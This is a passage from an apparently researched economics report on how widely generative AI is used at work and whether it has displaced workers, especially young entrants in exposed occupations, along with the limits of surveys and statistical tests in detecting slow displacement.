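Weighting can't explain most of the gap between the two business surveys. In the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues weighted the Bureau's answers by employment, and the share reporting AI use rose only from 18 to 32 percent. The other 46 points of the gap must come from something else, such as the wording of the questions, the choice of firms, or who answers. Allen suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use.

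Workers often start using a technology before their employer formally adopts it. Anyone can open a free chatbot in a browser, and early surveys found that many employees did so without approval. This may have explained some of the gap between adoption by workers and by firms in 2024. It probably explains less of the gap now that so many executives report using AI themselves.

The low cost of chatbots also affects the comparison with computers. Computers were expensive in 1984, so an employer who bought one presumably expected someone to use it regularly. A worker can try a chatbot for free, and one who uses it occasionally gives the same survey answer as one who uses it all day. Bick and colleagues similarly warn that equal adoption rates need not mean equal benefits.

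Many workers who use generative AI use it only occasionally. In November 2025, 40.7 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their job, but only 12 percent had used it every workday in the previous week. Gallup's February 2026 figures, reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, show 50 percent of employees using AI at work and 13 percent using it daily. Focaldata's *Workforce AI tracker* found that 65 percent of British and American workers had used AI in their job at least once, but around half used it less than once a month or never.

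AI use is also limited within most kinds of work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they did and which of those they regularly used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used it. But no task had a rate of AI use above 70 percent, and Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least half of workers used AI for fewer than 3 percent of tasks.

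That leaves plenty of room for AI use to deepen even if the number of users stops growing. Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, perhaps because learning to use it takes effort only once. Two people doing nearly the same work can therefore use AI very differently, so an exposure score for their occupation misses much of the variation. Depending on the score, exposure explains between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in adoption between occupations.

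Records of chatbot conversations have a different weakness, which is that they rarely show the user's occupation. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations in one dataset fall under editing documents, but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. Lawyers and researchers also edit, but as part of larger tasks. Researchers who use these records to work out which occupations rely most on AI can therefore get the wrong answer.

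### Hours, time saved and delegation

Hours of use are more informative than the number of users. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of workers who had used it in the previous week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent. The share of hours grew by 54 percent and the share of workers by 39 percent, so the average user was using it a little more.

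Executives also report using AI lightly. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Time saved is more closely related to displacement, because an employer can cut jobs only if the remaining workers or the machines can do the work. Workers' estimates of the time AI saved them rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of all work hours over roughly the same period. The later figure is 53 minutes a week for an average worker with a 40-hour week. If employers had used the whole increase to cut jobs, they would have eliminated about 0.3 percent of jobs a year, less than half the peak loss in the first section's slower example. Employers may instead have asked for more output, or workers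 may have kept the time for themselves.

These estimates are rough, and they could be too low where AI does the most work. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* explains that workers choose from a list of ranges ending at "more than 4 additional hours". A programmer whose software does several days' work in a week therefore gives the same answer as someone who saves five hours. The survey also covers only people who have jobs, so it misses the hours of anyone AI has already replaced.

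Both problems matter more as employers begin to hand whole tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little supervision. None of these surveys measures how much work agents do on their own. The Census Bureau counts virtual agents together with other examples of AI, such as voice recognition. When Bick and colleagues ask about tasks, they count a worker as a user whether AI helps with a report or writes all of it.

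The Decoder reports that messages on the business version of ChatGPT have grown eightfold since November 2024. Use among some customers has therefore grown much faster than the number of workers using AI. Human Progress' *Organizational AI Adoption Increases Significantly* quotes Gallup's finding that 77 percent of employees who use AI for coding or for automating processes say it has improved their productivity. These uses are closest to delegation, but they aren't the most common. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports that in a June 2025 Census survey, 4.5 percent of adults said their household had used AI instead of hiring a person. Unlike the first two figures, this is direct evidence of substitution, but it covers households rather than employers and predates the agents of 2026.

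The best measure of displacement would be the share of an occupation's work that AI does without a worker. Researchers had close equivalents for earlier technologies, such as the share of telephones on dial service and the share of cotton picked by machine. Asking telephone operators whether they used automatic switching would have revealed little about their prospects, because the equipment worked without them.

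The same problem makes it hard to interpret the low use of AI among office and administrative workers, whose exposure scores are high. Bick and colleagues suggest that limited technical skills and data privacy rules may hold these workers back. Those barriers may protect their jobs for a while, but an employer can replace clerks with an automated system even if the clerks have never used AI.

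## Employment since the release of ChatGPT

By mid-2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, national figures showed no wave of job losses from generative AI. But in several large datasets, young people in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind other young people. Economists disagree about how big that gap is and how much of it AI caused.

### The mix of occupations

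Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, used the dissimilarity index from the section on the census to measure how much the mix of American occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They compared the result with similar periods after computers and the internet arrived. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, they report that the mix changed marginally faster than in the earlier periods, but that the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The share of workers in highly exposed jobs hardly changed, and the share of unemployed people who came from those jobs did not rise.

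A later research review, published by Brookings in 2026, reaches the same conclusion for the first three years. It dates the computer era from 1984 and the internet era from 1996. The 1984 start makes the comparison with computers a little uneven, because a quarter of American workers already used a computer by then, whereas almost nobody used generative AI at work in November 2022. A similar pace of change would therefore be somewhat more remarkable for AI, if AI were causing it.

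The starting date also affects how unusual recent years look. From 2019 to 2024 the occupational mix changed faster than in several earlier decades, though more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s or 1950s. That period includes the pandemic, which moved many people between occupations for reasons unrelated to AI.

The Yale researchers acknowledge that an economy-wide measure would miss losses confined to a few occupations or groups of workers.

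### Unemployment in exposed occupations

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, tested whether unemployment had risen among the workers most exposed to AI. Anthropic sells AI, but the unemployment data come from the Current Population Survey, the public household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate.

Their exposure score counts a task only if a language model could in theory at least double the speed of the work and people already use Claude for it in their jobs. The score gives automated use full weight and assistance half. On this measure, AI covers 75 percent of computer programmers' work. Across all computer and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but AI covers 33 percent.

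Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest exposure scores with the 30 percent who scored zero, such as cooks and lifeguards. Unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group after ChatGPT's release, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. They estimate that their method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point.

The two groups are quite different. The exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Any event that affects office workers and cooks differently, as the pandemic did, will therefore change the gap between the two groups.

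Unemployment is also a poor measure of what happens to people looking for their first job. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation, and a new graduate may not have one. Others give up looking or go back to school, so they don't count as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. Starts in unexposed occupations held steady at about 2 percent a month, while starts in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. The two rates diverged in 2024. The fall averaged 14 percent over the period since ChatGPT's release and was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall.

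Anthropic later corrected the chart of these job starts, which had the labels of the two groups reversed, as TechInformed reports.

### Young workers on ADP's payrolls

The dispute over young workers began with *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow millions of workers month by month. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment across age groups. Between late 2022 and September 2025, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 percent, while the number of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6 to 9 percent.

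These raw figures could simply mean that the firms employing many young programmers were in trouble. To deal with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm. In simplified form, they treat the number of young workers in each firm's jobs at a given level of exposure as

usual number in those jobs × change affecting the whole firm × change particular to that level of exposure

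and estimate the last factor. Suppose a firm cuts young staff by 20 percent in its most exposed jobs and by 5 percent in its least exposed jobs. The method attributes the 5 percent to the firm's general situation, and the relative decline is 1 − 0.80/0.95, or 16 percent.

The decline estimated by this method was 13 percent in the first version of the paper, from August 2025, and 16 percent in the November 2025 version. The later version also gives its estimate as 15 log points, which converts to a fall of 14 percent. The estimates for older workers were much smaller and not statistically significant.

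The latest revision by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports a larger number, but for a different comparison. It sets the two most exposed fifths of occupations against the other three, without the within-firm adjustment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

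| Version | Data up to | Comparison | Relative decline, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Within firms | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Within firms | 16% |
| August 2026 | July 2025 | Across firms | 15% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Across firms | 19% |

The last two rows show that the gap has kept widening, but at a slightly slower rate. It grew by 15 points in the first 32 months and by 4 points in the next 11.

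Brynjolfsson and colleagues also reran their comparison of jobs within the same firm on improved data. The estimates were still in the same direction, but their size depended more on how they were calculated. This weakens the paper considerably, because the within-firm comparison was its best evidence against explanations other than AI.

A fall of 11 percent over 43 months is about 3.2 percent a year, below the 4 percent that the first section used as a cautious estimate of attrition. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen faster among women of this age, by 4.5 percent a year, than among men, by 2.5 percent.

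Attrition here, though, includes people who leave the group by getting older. Most of those who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026. The figures mainly compare one set of young people with the next, so employment in the group can fall without anyone losing a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that it fell largely because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they parted with more of them. Base pay hardly changed.

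Two patterns make AI a more plausible cause. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant. It also fell in occupations that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment rose in occupations that depend more on knowledge acquired through practice.

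The sample is large but not representative. The dashboard covers 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. It includes only firms with five continuous years of ADP records, so it leaves out new firms and firms that closed. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, mainly because of differences in education, health care and public administration.

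### Interest rates, remote work and other explanations

Critics have proposed several other reasons why young workers in these occupations did badly after 2022. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune. Borrowing costs rose sharply in 2022, and the Brookings review describes research showing that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall that year, before ChatGPT was released.

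In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. When they split occupations by interest-rate sensitivity, the most exposed ones had larger declines than average in both halves. They concede that their data on sensitivity are coarse and don't single out young workers, who may be more vulnerable to high rates than older ones. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

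Another possible cause is that many technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. However, Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, reports very similar results without technology firms or computer jobs. Customer service and clerical work also lost young workers. Firms in other industries may also have overhired during the pandemic, but then older workers in the same jobs should have suffered too.

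Remote work is harder to dismiss as an alternative explanation. Jobs done on a computer are exposed to AI and can also be done from home, and employers may be less willing to train beginners remotely or may send such jobs abroad. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, cites a study by Lambert and Schindler that analyzed the effects of AI exposure and remote work on hiring together. The link with AI exposure shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero, while the link with remote work remained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their gap persists when they control for remote work or exclude jobs that can be done from home. The two characteristics overlap so much that small differences in method can change which one appears to matter, and the disagreement is unresolved.

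Gan also raises a problem of timing. He scored more than 19,000 task descriptions by whether the worker produces something, such as a draft report, or judges whether it is right. White-collar occupations that involve a lot of producing have grown more slowly than others in every period he examined since 2012, with no break after 2022, so generative AI can't have started the trend.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge some divergence before generative AI came into wide use. When they compare jobs within firms, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to other causes. The later date arguably helps their case, because few firms had reorganised any work around AI in early 2023. They add that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline was more than the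 reversal of a temporary boom.

The answer also depends on how researchers define exposure. Gan finds no break when he uses his own score. With the most widely used score, which rates tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they take, the disadvantage of exposed occupations is steeper from 2022 to 2025 than from 2019 to 2022. The Brookings review also notes that scores based on possible use rank several clerical occupations very differently from scores based on actual use.

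Chandar replies that the ADP results look similar with a score based on actual use of Claude, and that a meaningless score would not predict employment. But a score that only identified office jobs would also predict employment if office jobs were declining for some other reason.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves report one further weakness, which is that the gap shrinks when they account for education.

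### The same gap after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the gap in public data and then for similar gaps in the past. Their main source records employment and hiring by industry, state and age. They compared the fifth of industries most exposed to AI with all others, from the year before ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025. The table shows their estimates converted into percentages, with the figure for older workers in other industries calculated from the others.

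| Age | Exposed industries | Other industries | Exposed relative to other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −13% | +9% | −20% |
| 35–44 | +2% | +7% | −5% |

Exposed industries did worse than others for both age groups, but much worse for the young. Dividing 0.80 by 0.95, the two ratios in the last column, gives a relative decline of 16 percent for young workers. Researchers call this a triple difference because it compares two dates, two kinds of industry and two age groups. It removes whatever affected exposed industries at all ages, which deals with some of the objections above.

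Meng and Chen then repeated the calculation for the years around two earlier recessions, before generative AI existed. Using the same list of exposed industries, they found relative declines of about 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–2009 recession. A gap of this size can therefore appear without AI, perhaps because employers short of money stop hiring beginners before they stop hiring others.

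In the earlier episodes, exposed industries also lost older workers, while this time the number of older workers in those industries held steady or grew slightly. The recent gap is also larger than usual outside downturns. But when Meng and Chen reassigned the exposure labels at random within broad sectors, gaps this large appeared about 12 percent of the time. The evidence that young workers lost ground in certain sectors is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI exposure was the reason.

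Their second source, the household survey that Massenkoff and McCrory used, has data up to September 2026 and shows a relative decline of about 12 percent. If every combination of occupation and state counts equally, regardless of size, the estimate drops to 2 percent and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

Meng and Chen also urge caution about the claim that employers cut hiring rather than jobs. Some people start and leave a job within the same quarter. Including them adds equally to hires and departures, which changes how much of the decline appears to come from each but leaves total employment the same. In their industry data, the fall in employment among young workers partly reflects a drop in hires who stayed through the end of the quarter, but the hiring rate did not fall in proportion.

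### Firms that adopted AI

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) tried to measure firms' actual use of AI instead of relying on exposure scores. They used online résumés and job advertisements collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work.

The résumés cover about 65 million American workers. According to Gan, the number of junior workers at adopting firms fell by about 9 percent compared with other firms in the year and a half after early 2023, while senior employment showed no abrupt change. The drop came from slower hiring, and departures did not increase. The comparison between firms is the weak point. Chandar notes that adopters already differed somewhat from other firms before adoption, and a firm that advertises for AI specialists probably differs in many other ways from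 one that doesn't.

The same company's more recent *AI Labor Market Tracker* (Revelio Labs, 2026) repeated the exercise in July and found that headcount had grown 27 percent more at adopting firms than at other firms. Senior headcount had grown 31 percent more and junior headcount 6 percent more. Adopting firms had again shifted towards senior staff, with the ratio of junior to senior workers falling by roughly a fifth relative to other firms, but this time their junior headcount had not lagged behind that of other firms.

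Revelio Labs adds that adopting firms were already growing faster before they adopted AI, so AI may not be why they hired more. Meng and Chen also mention a study that links use of Copilot, a coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

Job advertisements are a less reliable guide. In September 2026, Revelio Labs put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 29 percent, down from 40 percent in July. Hiring conditions rarely change that much in two months, so some of the movement is probably noise. Employers have also been posting a growing number of advertisements per hire for six years, so it is risky to treat a posting as a job.

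The clearest evidence against an effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) asked workers whether their employers encouraged them to use AI, then matched the answers to official employment records. According to Chandar, they found only small overall effects in data up to 2024, and no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that had and hadn't adopted AI. Direct answers from workers seem a better measure of adoption than the wording of job advertisements, and official records are more complete than online résumés.

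Even so, the Danish and American findings may not contradict each other. The Danish data end in 2024, the year when the ADP decline first becomes clear within firms, and Danish employers work under different labour institutions. Comparing adopters with other firms would also miss any response that both share. Revelio Labs suggests that some employers cut hiring in exposed jobs before installing any AI, because of what they expect it to do. If so, employment at firms without AI would not reliably show what would have happened if the technology did not exist.

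Evidence from other European countries is mixed. Chandar cites a British study by Klein Teeselink in which exposed firms and occupations sharply reduced entry-level hiring. Meng and Chen describe French research on permanent contracts that found less hiring of young people into highly exposed jobs, but also fewer terminations among them.

### The graduates of 2026

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, new graduates should be among the first affected. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment from June to August 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers.

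Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among young graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one generally raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They found some sign that unemployment was related to how easily people could do an occupation remotely, which gives a little support to the critics above.

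*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper published the same month, found that new graduates in the most exposed subjects had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower. Earnings fell partly because graduates went into lower-paying sectors.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison averages over all graduates, including nurses and teachers, so a problem concentrated in a few subjects might not show up. Also, a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, even though she may earn much less than she expected. Similarly, teenagers who could no longer get telephone work had moved into restaurant jobs.

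### Layoffs attributed to AI

Some employers have said that they are cutting staff because of AI, but these statements are weak evidence. The Brookings review points out that people who are regularly asked how they plan to save money with AI have an incentive to overstate its role in their decisions. A chief executive can announce an AI-driven layoff with some pride, but would be embarrassed to admit hiring too many people after the pandemic.

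People inside the industry also disagree. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called AI a convenient scapegoat and argued that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in playing down the harm. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

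A firm's announcement that software caused its layoffs can also be partly true. The firm may cut staff because sales fall and then use software instead of rehiring them, as happened with routine jobs in earlier recessions. It could then truthfully attribute the job losses to either the slump or the software.

In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) look for AI-related job losses in unemployment insurance claims, official records that don't rely on employers' explanations. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that natural disasters, economic disruptions and seasonal swings also affect claims, which makes it difficult to isolate a gradual influence like AI. Claims data also leave out the many unemployed people who never file, including most first-time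 jobseekers, who are usually ineligible.

Even an accurate count of layoffs would miss most of what the ADP and résumé studies found. A company that promotes five junior analysts and doesn't replace them has fewer junior workers but no layoffs to announce.

### How the findings fit together

If displacement begins with hiring, most of these results can be true at once. The ADP sample shows why the national totals would barely move. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the sample in November 2022, and between half and two thirds of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed young workers therefore equals only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of all jobs in the sample, spread over more than three and a half years. Even if all those jobs had reappeared in other occupations, the dissimilarity index would have risen by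 at most half a point.

Unemployment would not respond much either, because the people affected were never hired in the first place. Some take other work or stay in education, and those who become unemployed may have no previous occupation for the survey to record. Older workers in the same occupations keep their jobs and may become more valuable. German factories adjusted to robots in a similar way.

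This pattern differs from the one among telephone operators and in the patent data, where older workers lost most. Generative AI has so far spared experienced workers, perhaps because it reproduces what people learn from books better than what they learn on the job.

But the same findings would also fit if AI had had little effect. Employers hire fewer beginners when they are uncertain about the economy, as they did after 2001 and 2008, and that too would leave national totals and older workers mostly unaffected. The gap persisted after interest rates peaked and is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, so AI is likely contributing, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

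A hiring freeze also has delayed effects. Gan argues that people learn to judge work by first producing it, so a firm that stops hiring juniors may eventually have too few seniors who can check what the AI produces. This shortage would appear only when the missing recruits would have become senior, which in most professions is still years away.

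## Telling slow displacement from none

Most studies of the years since ChatGPT find little or no effect on total employment. These results fit both slow displacement and none, so they don't support one view over the other. A few years into a gradual change, total employment would be almost the same as if AI had displaced no one.

### The same gain, sudden or gradual

Esposito and Zhang, who are affiliated with the AI company micro1, built a model that shows how small the difference between slow displacement and none can be. In the model, a firm gives a task to AI when that costs less than paying a person, even after paying someone to check the result. This reduces the paid hours needed for each unit of output. New work then appears because cheaper production lets firms sell more and AI makes it easier for founders to develop new products. But firms need time to find more customers for their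 existing products, and in the main version of the model they take about three and a half years to get halfway to their new scale.

Esposito and Zhang then make AI 50 percent more efficient and reduce the effort of starting a new project by a quarter. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours immediately fall 4.6 percent and take about three years to recover. If the same gain is spread over seven years, paid hours are never more than 0.23 percent below what they would have been without it. Each year's saving is small, and firms are already expanding in response to earlier savings when the next arrives.

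If all the lost hours came from lost jobs, the sudden drop would eliminate about 7.8 million of America's roughly 170 million jobs. The gradual dip would eliminate about 390,000 over almost four years. That is around 100,000 a year, compared with the roughly 2.5 million people in the country who lose jobs each year by the official definition.

Esposito and Zhang looked for signs of either pattern in official records of job gains and losses at American workplaces in 72 industries, from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. They scored each industry by the share of its workers' tasks that a language model, or software built on one, could do in half the time. In the average industry, existing workplaces lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, including losses from closures, while new workplaces added jobs equal to 16.2 percent.

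Job losses at existing workplaces were 1.1 percentage points higher in industries one standard deviation more exposed than average. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, was 1.9 points. Economists usually look for an effect about twice as large as its standard error, so this one is indistinguishable from zero. Job gains at new workplaces were also unrelated to exposure.

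These results count against a sudden shock as large as the model's, because total employment did not drop by anything like 4.6 percent and exposed industries did not fall sharply behind. But they can't distinguish slow displacement from none. With existing and new workplaces combined, the more exposed industries did 0.85 points worse, with a standard error of 0.98, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 1.1. A loss of 2.8 points over three and a quarter years is nearly 0.9 points a year, slightly faster than the peak rate in the first section's slower illustration.

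Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the flat result is what their model predicts for a gradual gain, but also what we would see if there were no effect. They expect slow displacement to appear first within occupations and in the hiring of beginners, where the payroll studies found it, and only later in industry totals.

### How much depends on the model

The table shows the largest fall in paid hours under different assumptions about how quickly the efficiency gain spreads and how quickly firms expand their existing products.

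| Time for existing products to get halfway to their new scale | Sudden gain | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 7 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never expand | 4.46% | 1.91% | 0.91% | 0.59% | 0.26% |
| 3.5 years (main version) | 4.58% | 1.09% | 0.40% | 0.23% | 0.07% |
| 1 year | 4.61% | 0.50% | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| No time at all | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

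Esposito and Zhang judge that a fall of more than 2 percent would have been visible in payroll figures and that one below about 0.5 percent would not. By that standard, the data clearly rule out only the first three cases in the "sudden gain" column. Esposito and Zhang think the deeper falls in the two-year column would have shown up as a stall in job growth, but that is harder to establish because the period includes the recovery from the pandemic.

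The bottom row shows the main weakness in the case against sudden arrival. If firms could expand immediately, even a sudden gain would reduce paid hours by only 0.07 percent, so AI could have arrived abruptly without a detectable change in the totals. Some delay is realistic, given how long factories took to reorganise around electric motors, but the case against sudden arrival depends on assuming that delay as well as on the employment data.

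The recovery in paid hours after a sudden gain depends on how much less people choose to work as they become richer. If this effect is stronger than in the main version, hours don't return to their old level within 25 years.

The seven-year spread is also an assumption. Esposito and Zhang chose it to match growth in the number of AI users, which is a weak guide to how much work AI has taken over. The model can therefore illustrate what slow displacement would look like, but its results aren't evidence that displacement is slow.

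### How small an effect can researchers see?

Chance variation alone can hide a real effect. Suppose unemployment in an exposed group rises from 3 to 3.5 percent, and a survey questions a fresh random sample of *n* people in the group each year. With *p* as the starting rate, the standard error of the change is roughly

√(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 10,000 people a year, the standard error is about 0.24 points. The half-point rise is just over twice as large, so it would normally count as statistically significant. With 500 young workers a year, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and the same rise could not be distinguished from sampling noise.

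Even with the larger survey, researchers would miss the rise nearly half the time, because chance can make the measured change smaller than the real one. They would need to survey nearly 20,000 people a year to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Most AI studies also subtract the change in a comparison group, which adds that group's chance variation. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error grows to 0.34 points, too large to distinguish a half-point rise from chance. In the group of 500, unemployment would have to roughly double for researchers to detect the change reliably, even without a comparison group.

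The unemployment test used by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic could detect a difference of about one percentage point. They say it would reveal layoffs of everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, which would raise unemployment in the most exposed quarter from 3 to 43 percent. It should also detect a white-collar version of the Great Recession, with the rate in that quarter doubling to 6 percent.

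A slow decline is much harder to see in unemployment figures, because people keep finding new jobs while others lose theirs. Roughly,

extra unemployment = extra layoffs per year × average years out of work

If laid-off workers take six months to find another job, layoffs of 2 percent a year raise the unemployment rate by only one percentage point. An occupation that loses 2 percent of its jobs a year shrinks by 18 percent in a decade. The test could therefore barely detect the loss of almost a fifth of an occupation's jobs, even if every lost job meant a layoff.

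More precise studies also have difficulty telling slow displacement from none. According to Esposito and Zhang, the Danish study of AI adoption rules out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2 percent two years after adoption. Earnings or hours could still have fallen by nearly 1 percent a year.

*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) calculates that the smallest difference in employment growth its data could reliably detect is, at best, 0.70 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of AI hiring. The paper concludes that effects as large as any documented for earlier waves of automation would have gone undetected. This is probably too sweeping, since Liu and colleagues' patent measure implies an effect of a little over 1 point a year for exposed occupations.

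*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares employment data with an extreme case in which employers cut jobs to match all the hours AI saves. Workers report that AI saves them about 0.36 hours for each hour they use it. In the extreme case, an occupation whose workers use AI for a tenth of their hours would lose about 3.5 percent of its jobs.

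Meng and Chen then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations. The margin of error allowed a loss of up to 3.8 percent in such an occupation, so the comparison could not exclude even the extreme case. Their version of a comparison by Chandar allowed a loss of about 4.4 percent, so it could not exclude that case either.

Part of the reason is that AI saves only about 2 percent of all work hours, so there has been little to find. The first comparison also came close to ruling out the extreme case, so somewhat better data might settle the question. But the calculation assumes that AI hours rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure score, which nobody has verified, and Meng and Chen made several of their choices after seeing the results.

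### Job titles that outlast the work

Larger samples reduce chance variation but not errors that push every estimate in the same direction. One such error makes displacement look too slow, because people can lose tasks to a machine while keeping their job titles. Esposito and Zhang give the example of a lawyer or analyst who stops producing routine work and starts checking what AI produces. The number of lawyers stays the same, although a technology has taken over some of their paid work. Counts by broad occupation group miss even more of this change, as the census figures showed. Pay can also fall before employment does, as it did for handloom weavers.

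Lists of job titles have a related problem, because they can keep a title after the job has disappeared. Census Bureau staff use an index of about 35,000 occupational titles to classify the jobs that people write on their forms. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) explain in *New Frontiers* that the Bureau does not systematically remove titles that may have died out, in case someone reports them again. Anyone who used the index to count vanished jobs would therefore find far too few.

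Renaming causes the opposite error, making change look too fast. If "software developer" becomes "software applications developer", a careless comparison would count one job as lost and another as new. Autor and colleagues removed such cases using computer matching and manual checks.

### New work that enters the records late

Jobs that disappear from a payroll leave the statistics at once, while new kinds of work may take years to appear in them. This makes the net loss of work look faster and larger than it is.

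Autor and colleagues used the Census index to measure new work, meaning jobs and job titles that did not exist before a given date. They compared successive editions and found that about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. Among professionals, the share was 74 percent. Nobody had counted the workers in each title, so they estimated

workers in new titles = workers in the occupation × new titles / all titles

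If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, for example, the method assigns 5 percent of its workers to new work.

Later evidence suggests this method overstates the total. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) used confidential census data to match people's own descriptions of their jobs to the index. They found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 had titles added since 1970, whereas the older method implied about one in three. The older method assumes that a new title immediately attracts as many workers as an average one. The direct count is probably slightly too low, because job descriptions had to match new titles more closely than old ones. The 60 percent figure covers a longer period, which gave new titles more time to attract workers, but it is probably too high as well.

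Both methods date new work by when the Census Bureau listed it. As MIT News points out, the Bureau lists a job once enough people do it, rather than when someone first does it. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010, although both jobs already existed. The index used in the 2026 study was last updated in 2018, so it has no separate title for any job that generative AI has created.

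In Esposito and Zhang's model, if hours in new activities take an average of one to three years to reach the statistics, a true dip of 0.23 percent appears as one of 0.6 to 1.0 percent. The recovery then appears to come after 8 to 12 years instead of 7.

Some new work may never appear on a payroll. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Based on revenue, Esposito and Zhang estimate that the new businesses are equivalent to about 1.3 million payroll jobs, though most such businesses are part-time. These figures don't show that AI caused the growth, and some of the owners may be people who lost a job and couldn't find another.

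### People whom nobody hired

Layoff counts understate the speed of displacement when employers shrink an occupation by leaving vacancies unfilled. Suppose an employer has 100 clerks, 4 percent leave each year, and software makes it unnecessary to replace them. After five years about 82 clerks remain, but a survey of displaced workers would record no losses. The people who would have filled the other 18 jobs don't know that those jobs would have existed.

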